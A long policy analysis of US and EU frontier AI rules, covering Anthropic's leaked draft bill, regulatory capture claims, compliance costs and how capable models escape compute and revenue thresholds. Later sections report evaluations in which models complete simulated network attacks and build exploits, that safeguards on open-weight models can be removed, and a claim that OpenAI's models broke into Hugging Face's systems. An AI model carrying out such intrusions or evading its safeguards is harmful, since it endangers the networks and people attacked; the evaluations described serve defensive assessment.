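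Safety advocates objected that the draft was too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares it with the FRONTIER Act and finds three main faults, including that evaluators would not need a licence or have to meet any government standard. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

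Anthropic's draft would also make it harder to stop a dangerous model than the FRONTIER Act would. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can issue an order and defend it afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would first have to convince a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, complained that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

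Third, Hashim objects that the draft would override state safety laws without letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for a safe model. If the rules became outdated, only Congress could strengthen them. But Hashim thinks the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research.

Anthropic defended the purpose of its draft bill but accepted some of the criticism of its wording. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company would change the draft. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a fuller response from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted from Congress,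 and that its risk threshold came from California law and Anthropic was willing to reconsider it. He also said the company would rewrite the section on state laws to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

Cimino defended the role of the courts, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse. Cimino said courts can act quickly in an emergency, as they do over workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it later. The FRONTIER Act largely meets both concerns, because the Secretary can act quickly but the order expires and the developer can challenge it.

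### Whether large developers captured the rules

*Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Sacks, then still at the White House, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that hurt start-ups. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (Fortune, 2026) reports that he repeated the charge this August. In Sacks's account, Anthropic wants rules so strict that only it can easily comply, which would eliminate competition from start-ups and open-weight models.

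In its letter supporting SB 53, which the Assembly committee quotes, Anthropic praised the bill for exempting smaller companies that "should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens". If Anthropic were following the strategy Sacks alleged, it should have asked for expensive duties that also covered small developers. Anthropic sent the letter before Sacks made the accusation, so the letter was not a response to it.

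The committee's list of registered positions also fits the charge poorly. Anthropic is the only leading AI developer among the bill's supporters, most of which are unions, civil society groups and AI safety organisations. Elicit, a much smaller AI company, also supported it. The opponents include several trade associations that represent large technology firms.

These records show companies' stated positions but not what they asked for in private, and the committee warned that some groups might not have updated their positions after the latest amendments. The records also do not show who persuaded legislators to raise the revenue threshold to $500 million. Start-ups and their investors gained the most from that change. Google and Meta gained nothing directly, since their revenue is far above both the old and new thresholds.

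A narrower version of the charge is more plausible. Anthropic wrote in its letter that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many other leading developers already followed, and create a level playing field. Complying with such a law costs Anthropic little and costs more for a rival that has neglected safety, so Anthropic may gain from it as the theory of raising rivals' costs predicts. But those rivals are other large developers, because the law exempts small ones from writing a framework. The law may also benefit the public, since it is meant to discourage developers from cutting safety work to compete.

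The leaked draft supports the original charge more strongly, because it lowers the compute threshold and could cover companies that SB 53 leaves out entirely. However, the safety advocates' criticism is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep start-ups out. Audits by evaluators with no licence and no required standard would probably be cheap, which would make them a poor barrier to entry. Limits on the government's power to block models would help every developer, including Anthropic's smaller rivals.

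Regulatory capture can also mean that companies obtain lenient rules for themselves, and the draft is better evidence of this. Under the draft, Anthropic would have faced less demanding evaluators and a weaker emergency power than under the FRONTIER Act, and states could not have filled the gap. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic feared the government enforcing rules against it more than the government failing to enforce rules against everyone.

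Anthropic has a reasonable answer to part of this. A spokesperson told Politico that the draft reflected proposals the company had openly promoted since June, so the leak did not expose a hidden policy. A company can also fear that a power to halt models would be abused without wanting to escape regulation. But Anthropic's commercial interest, not that fear, explains the proposal that evaluators should need no licence.

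SB 53 followed the same pattern. As the bill advanced, legislators exempted more mid-sized developers from its full duties. They also removed audits and cut penalties for the largest developers. So far, the record contains more evidence of large developers weakening their own obligations than of them imposing any on start-ups.

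## What the obligations cost an AI developer

Large developers have resisted duties such as outside audits. Public cost estimates exist for only a few of these duties, and most of those estimates were made for related laws on privacy or government reporting. The table therefore relies on assumed amounts for a developer with two frontier models that spends $10 million a year on compliance. The amounts include only spending that the developer would not have made without the law.

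| Obligation | What the cost depends on | Assumed cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Mostly fixed per firm | $1.2 million |
| Model reports | Number of models and major changes | $0.4 million |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Number of models and major changes | $4 million |
| Outside audit | Mostly fixed per firm | $1 million |
| Incident reporting | Fixed for staff, then rises with use | $0.8 million |
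| Security of model weights | Number of sites that hold the weights | $2 million |
| Legal staff | Number of jurisdictions | $0.6 million |
| Delay | Sales lost while waiting | Not included |

### Estimates for each duty

The nearest official figure for the cost of a safety framework comes from California's privacy rules. Economists working for the state estimated that a business would need 120 hours for its first privacy risk assessment, which costs $6,768 at an average wage of $56.40 an hour. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) objects that many small firms would have to hire consultants at about $148 an hour, raising the cost to $17,760. A frontier framework takes far more work than a privacy assessment, and under the FRONTIER Act a developer that newly enters the large tier could have as little as 90 days to publish one. As with the privacy assessment, a firm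 without its own lawyers would probably pay more for the same document.

A more direct estimate exists for the time companies would spend reporting to the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), part of the US Commerce Department, proposed quarterly reports from companies planning training runs above 10^26 operations. It expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total and between zero and 15 companies to file them. If 15 companies filed, each would spend about 333 hours a year. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, so nobody could compare the estimate with actual reporting times.

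Trade groups called the estimate far too low. Rinehart asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers, and their estimates for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. The chatbots' estimates are weak evidence, but 1,140 hours at $148 an hour would cost only about $169,000. The highest figure Rinehart cites, $815,500 a year, came from an executive at a cryptocurrency payments firm. That is little more than 1% of the $70 million that *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) estimates for the computing for a training run of 10^26 operations. The dispute over reporting hours therefore has little bearing on who can train a frontier model.

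Tests for dangerous capabilities probably cost much more, and a developer has to repeat them for each new model. One kind of test compares people who can use the model with people who have only the internet. Suppose a trial pays 100 participants $5,000 each, or $500,000 in total. Testing two models in four areas of risk would then cost $4 million, before paying any experts. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) warns that a large firm could manage such tests but the cost might be prohibitive for a smaller one.

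Audits may be expensive because few people are qualified to do them. The FRONTIER Act would require auditors to have experience working with experts in frontier model safety, and a new developer would compete with OpenAI and Google for those auditors. The law professor Martin Ebers argues in the Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze?* that permanent audits would add cost without improving safety, because auditors cannot foresee catastrophic misuse any better than developers can. This is a fair objection to audits of whether a model is safe, but a weaker one to the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit, which would check only whether a developer follows its own framework.

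Incident reporting costs more when the deadlines are short. According to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*, the EU's code of practice sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

The cost of physical security depends mainly on the number of sites. Guarding one entrance around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time guards, whether the building holds one model or ten. A start-up that rents computing power shares this cost with the data centre's other customers. Developers also have a commercial reason to protect their weights, so a law adds only the cost of security beyond what they would have bought anyway. A developer that publishes its weights avoids most of the expense after release.

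Delay and engineers' time are easy to overlook. *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023) points out that when engineers answer regulators' questions, companies still record their pay as research and development. A start-up that spends $30 million a year and has no other product to sell would use up $15 million during a six-month wait. A large developer might lose more in sales but could fund itself from its existing products. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act set no fixed waiting period and let developers publish a model report on the day of release, so for now the length of any delay depends mostly on how long the tests take.

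### Official estimates for the EU AI Act

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance for a €170,000 high-risk system would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. That July, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, predicted much higher costs, totaling €31 billion over five years. It warned that a small firm with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 to make one high-risk system compliant and lose 40% of its profit.

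Both sides relied on the same study, which the Brussels think tank CEPS had helped to prepare for the Commission. The study estimated the full cost of compliance at up to 17% of the cost of a system. CEPS replied that this maximum applied only to firms that weren't already doing any of the required work, and only for high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5% to 15% of the total. Most of the €400,000 was the one-off cost of setting up a quality management system, so comparing it with a single year's profit made it look like an annual cost.

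CEPS made the stronger case about the €31 billion estimate, which assumed that most AI spending would bear the maximum cost. The Commission's figure may still be too low for a firm with no compliance processes in place. Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated in 2024 that bringing one high-risk system into compliance would cost about $600,000, roughly 40 times the top of the Commission's range, and $100,000 a year afterwards.

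None of these estimates covers frontier models, because the 2021 proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) did cover them, using the strict version of the Act that the European Parliament wanted. It estimated that compliance would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with 10^24 to 10^26 operations. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, so it had a reason to find low costs, although it described its assumptions as very conservative. The EU's later code of practice acknowledges that managing systemic risk deserves significant investment but gives no figure.

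### A $10 million bill at three scales

The FRONTIER Act's three-year spending thresholds average about $333 million a year for the large tier and $3.3 billion a year for the very large tier. The table's last column counts only model reports and incident reporting, which together cost $1.2 million in the assumed budget.

| Developer | AI spending a year | Full duties, $10 million | Basic duties, $1.2 million |
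|---|---|---|---|
| Small developer | $30 million | 33% | 4% |
| Bottom of the large tier | $333 million | 3% | 0.4% |
| Bottom of the very large tier | $3.3 billion | 0.3% | 0.04% |

For a developer in the very large tier, compliance is a minor expense. Even if a licensed verifier raised compliance costs to $50 million, that would be only 1.5% of its spending. The main obstacle to entry at this scale is the cost of chips, electricity and researchers.

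For a developer at the bottom of the large tier, spending 3% of its budget on compliance is noticeable but unlikely to decide whether it enters. In Salop's model, a 3% rise in the cost of entry removes about 1.5% of firms. Compliance would have to cost about $100 million a year, ten times the assumed amount, to take 30% of the developer's spending. Computing is therefore probably the main obstacle to entry here as well.

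For a developer at the frontier, the training run costs far more than compliance. Developers rarely publish training costs, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* cites an estimate of $41 million for the run that produced GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. It also quotes a 2024 prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models then in training would cost about $1 billion and the next generation about $10 billion. A $10 million compliance bill would add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion run and 0.1% to the cost of a $10 billion run.

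A bill equal to a third of its spending could easily keep a small developer from starting at all. Until recently, small developers could not have afforded to train a frontier model anyway. *Training Compute Thresholds* puts the cost of a run of 10^26 operations at $70 million in 2024, and *SB 53 FAQs* reports expert estimates in the high tens of millions. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same run costs about $30 million today and will cost less than $20 million by the end of 2028. Small developers will then be able to cross the compute threshold, and whether they owe $10 million or $1.2 million will matter a great deal.

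The EU's lower threshold could cause this problem sooner, because a small developer above 10^25 operations owes nearly the same testing and security duties as a large one. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that training a model at that threshold costs tens of millions of euros. *Training Compute Thresholds* estimates only $7 million, but that covers only chip rental for the final run, not staff or earlier experiments. By either estimate, a $10 million compliance bill would be a serious barrier. If The Future Society is right, though, compliance would cost at most 1.34% of the investment, or about €400,000 for a €30 million model, and would deter few developers. Better evidence on the cost of testing would help most in deciding which view is right.

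### What happened under the GDPR

The closest digital evidence of how compliance costs affect competition comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. A week after the law took effect, websites had cut their use of vendors by 15%. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, so vendor concentration rose by 17%.

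The R Street Institute's *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They're Meant to Prevent* presents the 17% rise as immediate consolidation but leaves out Johnson and colleagues' finding that the overall changes in vendor use and concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018. The effect did last among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. Websites may have gone back to small vendors because they saw little enforcement, so the reversal doesn't prove that compliance was cheap.

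*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, by Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and found longer-lasting harm. It concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and that the entry of new apps fell by half. The exits alone may not mean much, since the owner of a barely used app might withdraw it to avoid even a small duty. The fall in entry is more worrying, because it is hard to predict which new apps people will value. In the paper's model, consumers eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps, not counting any gain in privacy.

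Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and Peng used records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European firms with similar American ones. After the GDPR, European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less processing, as if the law had raised the cost of data by 20% on average. The "25 percent tax" that R Street reports for smaller companies is a rise in their cost of data, not a tax on income. If data makes up 4% of a firm's costs, a 25% rise adds 1% to the total. The rise for smaller companies is only modestly above the average, so most of this cost seems to grow with the amount of data a firm uses.

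*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written for Andreessen Horowitz, cites research that found that profits fell 12% at small companies after the GDPR, compared with less than 5% at large ones.

The GDPR covers far more firms than any frontier AI law. It applies to almost any business that handles the personal data of people in the EU, including a two-person app company, while the Bureau of Industry and Security expected its frontier rule to cover at most 15 companies. The GDPR also limits how firms use personal data, which they handle every day, whereas a frontier law mostly requires them to study and report rare dangers. The GDPR's record is therefore a reason for caution about imposing uniform duties on thousands of small AI businesses, but it is much weaker evidence about SB 53, which does not cover those businesses.

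### AI that automates compliance

O'Keefe and Frazier argue that AI will make many compliance tasks cheap. Software agents could run safety tests, look for weaknesses in other models, write transparency reports, watch for security breaches, follow changes in the law and answer regulators' questions. Some developers already use AI to search their models for flaws. Because much of this work is a fixed cost, automating it would help small developers most.

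Other costs would remain, because an AI agent cannot guard a data centre, replace human participants in a trial or shorten a legally required waiting period. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore disagree with the law professor Paul Ohm, who expects the cost of complying with most rules to fall almost to zero.

A developer would also remain liable for a report that its software wrote, unless lawmakers changed the law. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that a statute could protect firms from negligence suits if they properly used an approved compliance tool. This would cut a developer's legal costs, but if the tool missed a danger, the victims might have nobody to sue.

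In the assumed $10 million budget, the framework, reports, incident work and legal staff cost $3 million. If automation cut that by 80% and halved the $4 million for testing, while audit and security costs stayed the same, the total would fall to $5.6 million. A developer at the bottom of the large tier would save about 1% of its spending. For a developer that spends $30 million a year, full compliance would still take 19% of spending, so a lighter tier would still be needed.

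Cheap testing also has to be reliable. A developer that uses a model to test a close copy of that model may miss a flaw that both share. An outside tester using a different model would reduce that risk, but the developer would have to pay the tester and give it access to the model being tested.

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* proposes an "automatability trigger", which would delay a duty until AI could make compliance cheap. In its example, a rule on exporting dangerous models would take effect one month after the Commerce Secretary found a tool that could identify them for at most $10,000 each. The tool would have to miss at most 1% of dangerous models and wrongly flag at most 1% of safe ones. This trigger would cap the cost for every firm, whereas a compute threshold only tries to ensure that the firms that pay are rich.

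The accuracy standard would be hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a tool misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, officials would have to test it on about 300 of them without a miss, and that many may not exist. Strictly applied, the trigger might never take effect. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that a dangerous capability could arrive before the tool that detects it. The trigger is better suited to paperwork requirements, because a late report does less damage than a missed weapon risk.

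### Firms that build on others' models

Most small AI companies do not train frontier models. They pay to use one or adapt an open-weight model, so they could bear part of a developer's compliance costs even if they have no obligations themselves. The direct effect on prices should be small. If a developer with $5 billion in revenue passed on all of a $10 million compliance cost, a start-up that pays it $100,000 a year would pay $200 more. Since most of that cost is fixed, the developer might not raise its price at all.

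Contract terms could matter more. Ebers criticizes the version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 for putting every duty on the original developer, even though a firm that adapts the model may remove its safeguards. Perault and Ramaswamy add that developers of open-weight models cannot control what others do with them. A developer that fears liability for its customers' conduct might refuse risky customers or demand proof of their safety measures. A start-up with no legal department would find it harder to provide such proof than a bank would.

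Spreading duties along the chain instead means that small firms have to comply directly. The EU does this for high-risk uses, and California's AB 1018, a 2025 proposal on automated decisions, would have done something similar. In *The hidden price tag of California’s AI oversight bill* (2025), Rinehart used four language models to estimate that AB 1018 would cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over ten years. Those figures are as uncertain as the earlier chatbot estimates. Even the low end, $200,000 a year, would be 10% of revenue for a company with $2 million in annual revenue, so rules on the use of AI could burden small firms far more than rules on frontier training do.

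A small firm might also become a frontier developer unintentionally by fine-tuning a large model. The FRONTIER Act's text, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, counts both the original training run and any later fine-tuning toward a model's compute. If a start-up spends $50,000 fine-tuning an open-weight model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the Act probably does not cover the start-up, because it defines a frontier developer as one that used that much computing itself. But the wording leaves some doubt, and a start-up that wrongly assumed it was exempt could face fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to publish a report. The European Commission reduced this kind of uncertainty in its 2025 guidelines, which generally treat a firm that modifies a model as the model's provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

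## How capable systems can come from exempt developers

A developer can owe few or no duties under frontier AI laws because it earns too little, its model took too little computing to train, or it only modified a model that someone else trained. None of these conditions limits what the model can do. How much the exemptions matter therefore depends on how often these developers produce capable models, and how soon they do so after the largest developers have built similar ones.

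### Laboratories with money but little revenue

When OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, it probably had the most capable language model in the world. Its revenue that year was reportedly about $28 million, so a revenue threshold of $500 million would have exempted it.

Investors have since funded similar laboratories on a larger scale. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company raised about $3 billion within a year and said its first product would be a safe superintelligence, so it planned to earn nothing until then. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, and it raised about $2 billion before it sold anything. In July 2026 it released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz.

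Inkling's total parameter count is not enough to determine whether it passes a compute threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, and many large models activate only a small share of their parameters for each token. With 20 trillion tokens and every parameter active, training a model of Inkling's size would take about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just above the US threshold. With 50 billion active parameters, it would take 6 × 10^24, which is below the EU's lower threshold.

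Suppose a laboratory with no revenue does train a model above 10^26 operations. Its duties then depend mostly on whether it releases the model.

| Law or bill | If it releases the model | If it keeps the model to itself |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | Model report, incident reports | Incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act | Model report, incident reports, possible emergency order | Incident reports, possible emergency order |
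| EU AI Act | Full duties for systemic risk | Few or none unless it plans to offer the model in the EU |

The right-hand column is more worrying. A company like Safe Superintelligence could work for years on models it never releases, and California would learn about them only after a serious incident, because only developers above the revenue threshold have to send the state summaries of internal risks. Employees are another possible source of information. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, notes in *More on SB 53* (2025) that most of the law's whistleblower protections apply at frontier developers of all sizes.

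SB 53 assigns developers to tiers based on the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company that earned $300 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would stay in the lower tier until January 2028, perhaps through two generations of models.

Counting affiliates' revenue closes part of this gap. Outside researchers estimated that xAI used more than 10^26 operations to train Grok 3, at a time when its own sales were small. But Elon Musk controlled both xAI and the social network X, whose revenue was well above $500 million, so SB 53 would probably have counted xAI as a large developer if it had been in force. An independent laboratory with many minority investors has no such affiliate.

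Only a handful of companies can raise billions of dollars before they have customers, so officials could easily identify them.

### Better algorithms

A developer with less money can also wait for training to become more efficient. Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. At the central rate, the computing needed falls tenfold in about 2.2 years.

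| Time for required compute to halve | Time for a tenfold saving | Time for a hundredfold saving |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |
| 8 months | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 14 months | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |

If a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, a developer could reproduce it below the US threshold once the compute required has halved about 2.3 times, which would take about a year and a half at the central rate. A developer could reproduce it below the EU threshold of 10^25 after nearly four years.

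These times may be underestimates for small developers. Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that most of the measured gains depend on scale, with newer methods saving a great deal of computing in large training runs but much less in small ones. An average over 2012 to 2023 may also be a poor guide now that AI systems help with the research.

More efficient algorithms let a small developer build what was at the frontier one to four years earlier. How dangerous that is depends on how well people have prepared in the meantime. Large developers use the better algorithms too, so efficiency alone does not let a small developer overtake them.

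### Ability added after the main training run

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that training compute is becoming a worse proxy for what a model can do. When lawmakers first proposed compute thresholds, developers used roughly 99% of training compute for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from much of the internet. The rest went to post-training, which adjusts the model's behaviour. Developers then began using post-training to teach models to reason through hard problems, which raised its share to between 10% and 20% by mid-2025, according to industry observers.

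SB 53 counts the computing a developer uses for post-training, but post-training may make a model much more capable while adding little to the total. If pretraining took 6 × 10^25 operations and post-training made up 20% of the total, the total would be only 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

GLM-5.3, a recent Chinese model, illustrates how much post-training can add. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced it less than two months after releasing the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's statement that both use the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training". The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is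 nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 trailed only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same benchmark among the models Z.ai tested. This second result is less reliable than the first because Z.ai chose which models to compare.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is even cheaper. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned an existing 32-billion-parameter model on answers from its much larger R1 model. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6% of the problems from a difficult mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the original model with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, it solved 47%.

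Distillation seems less useful for rare skills, perhaps because the stronger model's ordinary answers contain few examples of them. The Decoder suggests this may be one reason Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is much worse than the leading models at building exploits.

A user can also improve a model's results by letting it compute for longer on each task, which training thresholds don't count. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that spends time reasoning before it answers, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics in 2024 but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports the same effect in hacking tests, where the model's performance kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens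 and would probably have improved beyond it.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices make an unreliable model more useful because its user can afford repeated attempts. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. In a real network, though, failed attempts might alert the defenders.

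### Open-weight models

Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets its abilities without training a large model. Chilson reads SB 53 as placing no duties on a company that customises another developer's model, and that reading would also exempt an individual who does so.

The strongest open-weight models that the US and UK governments tested in 2026 came from Chinese developers. Not all of these companies have large revenues. Z.ai reported revenue of 312 million yuan (about $43 million) for 2024, so even tenfold growth the following year would have left it below California's threshold.

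GLM-5.3 is probably also below the US compute threshold. It has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Even if all of them were active, pretraining would need about 52 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, more than developers of open-weight models have usually reported. Z.ai has emphasised how much it expanded post-training, which could add to the total. Unless post-training added a great deal, GLM-5.3, the most capable open-weight model for hacking, falls outside the frontier laws of California and New York on both counts.

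Covering Z.ai under SB 53 would not have changed much. The law's basic duties would not have stopped the release, and California would struggle to collect a fine from a company in Beijing.

The release gave users control over the model's safeguards. AISI explains that a developer can monitor use, block requests and ban users only while it controls access to the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still works to some extent after release, but people with the weights can often reverse it easily. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested GLM-5.2 and found that its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of US models, but that it seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. According to CAISI's full report, people who host such a model themselves can get round its safeguards, however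 robust those safeguards are.

Open-weight models also have security benefits. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A company can run such a model on its own computers, so it doesn't have to share sensitive data about a breach with an AI provider.

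### How long the delay lasts

Estimates from 2026 put open-weight models four to eight months behind the leading closed ones. This lag is the best available measure of how soon a capability spreads beyond its first developer's control.

| Who measured it | What they compared | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
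| CAISI | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on long ones |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI based its four-month average on an index that combines many benchmarks. The estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026), which summarises CAISI's evaluation. The estimate for GLM-5.3 comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

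Developers can train for public benchmarks, which may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public with private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that is right, Epoch AI's estimate of four months should be nearly eight. AISI's estimate may instead slightly overstate the gap, because its researchers made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

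It is hard to tell whether the delay is shrinking. For hacking, it has shrunk from the six to ten months that AISI measured through most of 2025. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, so that delay has not shrunk.

These delays are much shorter than the 2.2 years it takes for efficiency to improve tenfold, so better algorithms alone cannot explain how open-weight developers keep up. They must also be training on a large scale, gaining a lot from post-training, or learning from the leading models' outputs.

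Open-weight models can exceed a compute threshold. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and may well have taken more than 10^26 operations to train. Epoch AI's work on consumer hardware is a better guide to models that clearly fall below the threshold. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

A reasonable estimate is therefore that a new frontier capability reaches an open-weight model after four to eight months and a small model, well below the US threshold, after about a year. A newcomer training from scratch with a tenth of the original computing power, without help from existing models, would need roughly two years.

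### The spread of autonomous hacking

Among dangerous capabilities, hacking has the clearest record of when AI models acquired it. AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", in which a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts.

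Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. It finished the same attack in one of ten attempts in a joint test, reported in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Its weights were public by 30 July, according to Callahan's *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* (2026). By this measure, autonomous hacking took less than four months to go from a restricted model to one that anyone could download.

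Kimi K3's one success in ten exaggerates how far it had caught up. It reached step 17 on average, while Mythos Preview had averaged 22 and the best US models by then averaged 28.5. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February, had averaged 16. Kimi K3 was also weak at building exploits. It did not achieve full control of the target program in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20.

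GLM-5.3 was a closer match. Its weights came out in late August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Researchers at Epoch AI used it to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. The security firm Irregular found that it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though the leading closed models did better.

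None of these tests measures attacks on well-defended organisations. The network in "The Last Ones" has no active defenders, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to. Many hospitals and local governments may have networks like these.

Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert found no serious attack publicly linked to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. This counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weak evidence that the model is safe, because victims often discover a breach months later and attackers rarely reveal which model they used.

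### Whether the exemption makes sense

Chilson makes the most direct criticism of SB 53's revenue threshold: "A 10^26‑FLOP model doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it." Chilson argues that if the legislature is worried about what powerful models can do, the developer's revenue is irrelevant, and the exemption must be a political compromise. But Chilson does not want to extend the law to start-ups, because Chilson thinks the risks are small and SB 53's burdens outweigh its benefits for companies of every size. Someone who thinks the risks are large could accept the same criticism and conclude that the law should cover start-ups too.

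In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature partly concedes the point, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk. Chilson advises exempt firms to plan as if the exemption will narrow or disappear. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that only new legislation can update the law.

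The future the legislature described seems close, at least for hacking. In April, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. By September, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model behind the frontier, had similar skill at building exploits. It remains unproven whether this skill poses a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

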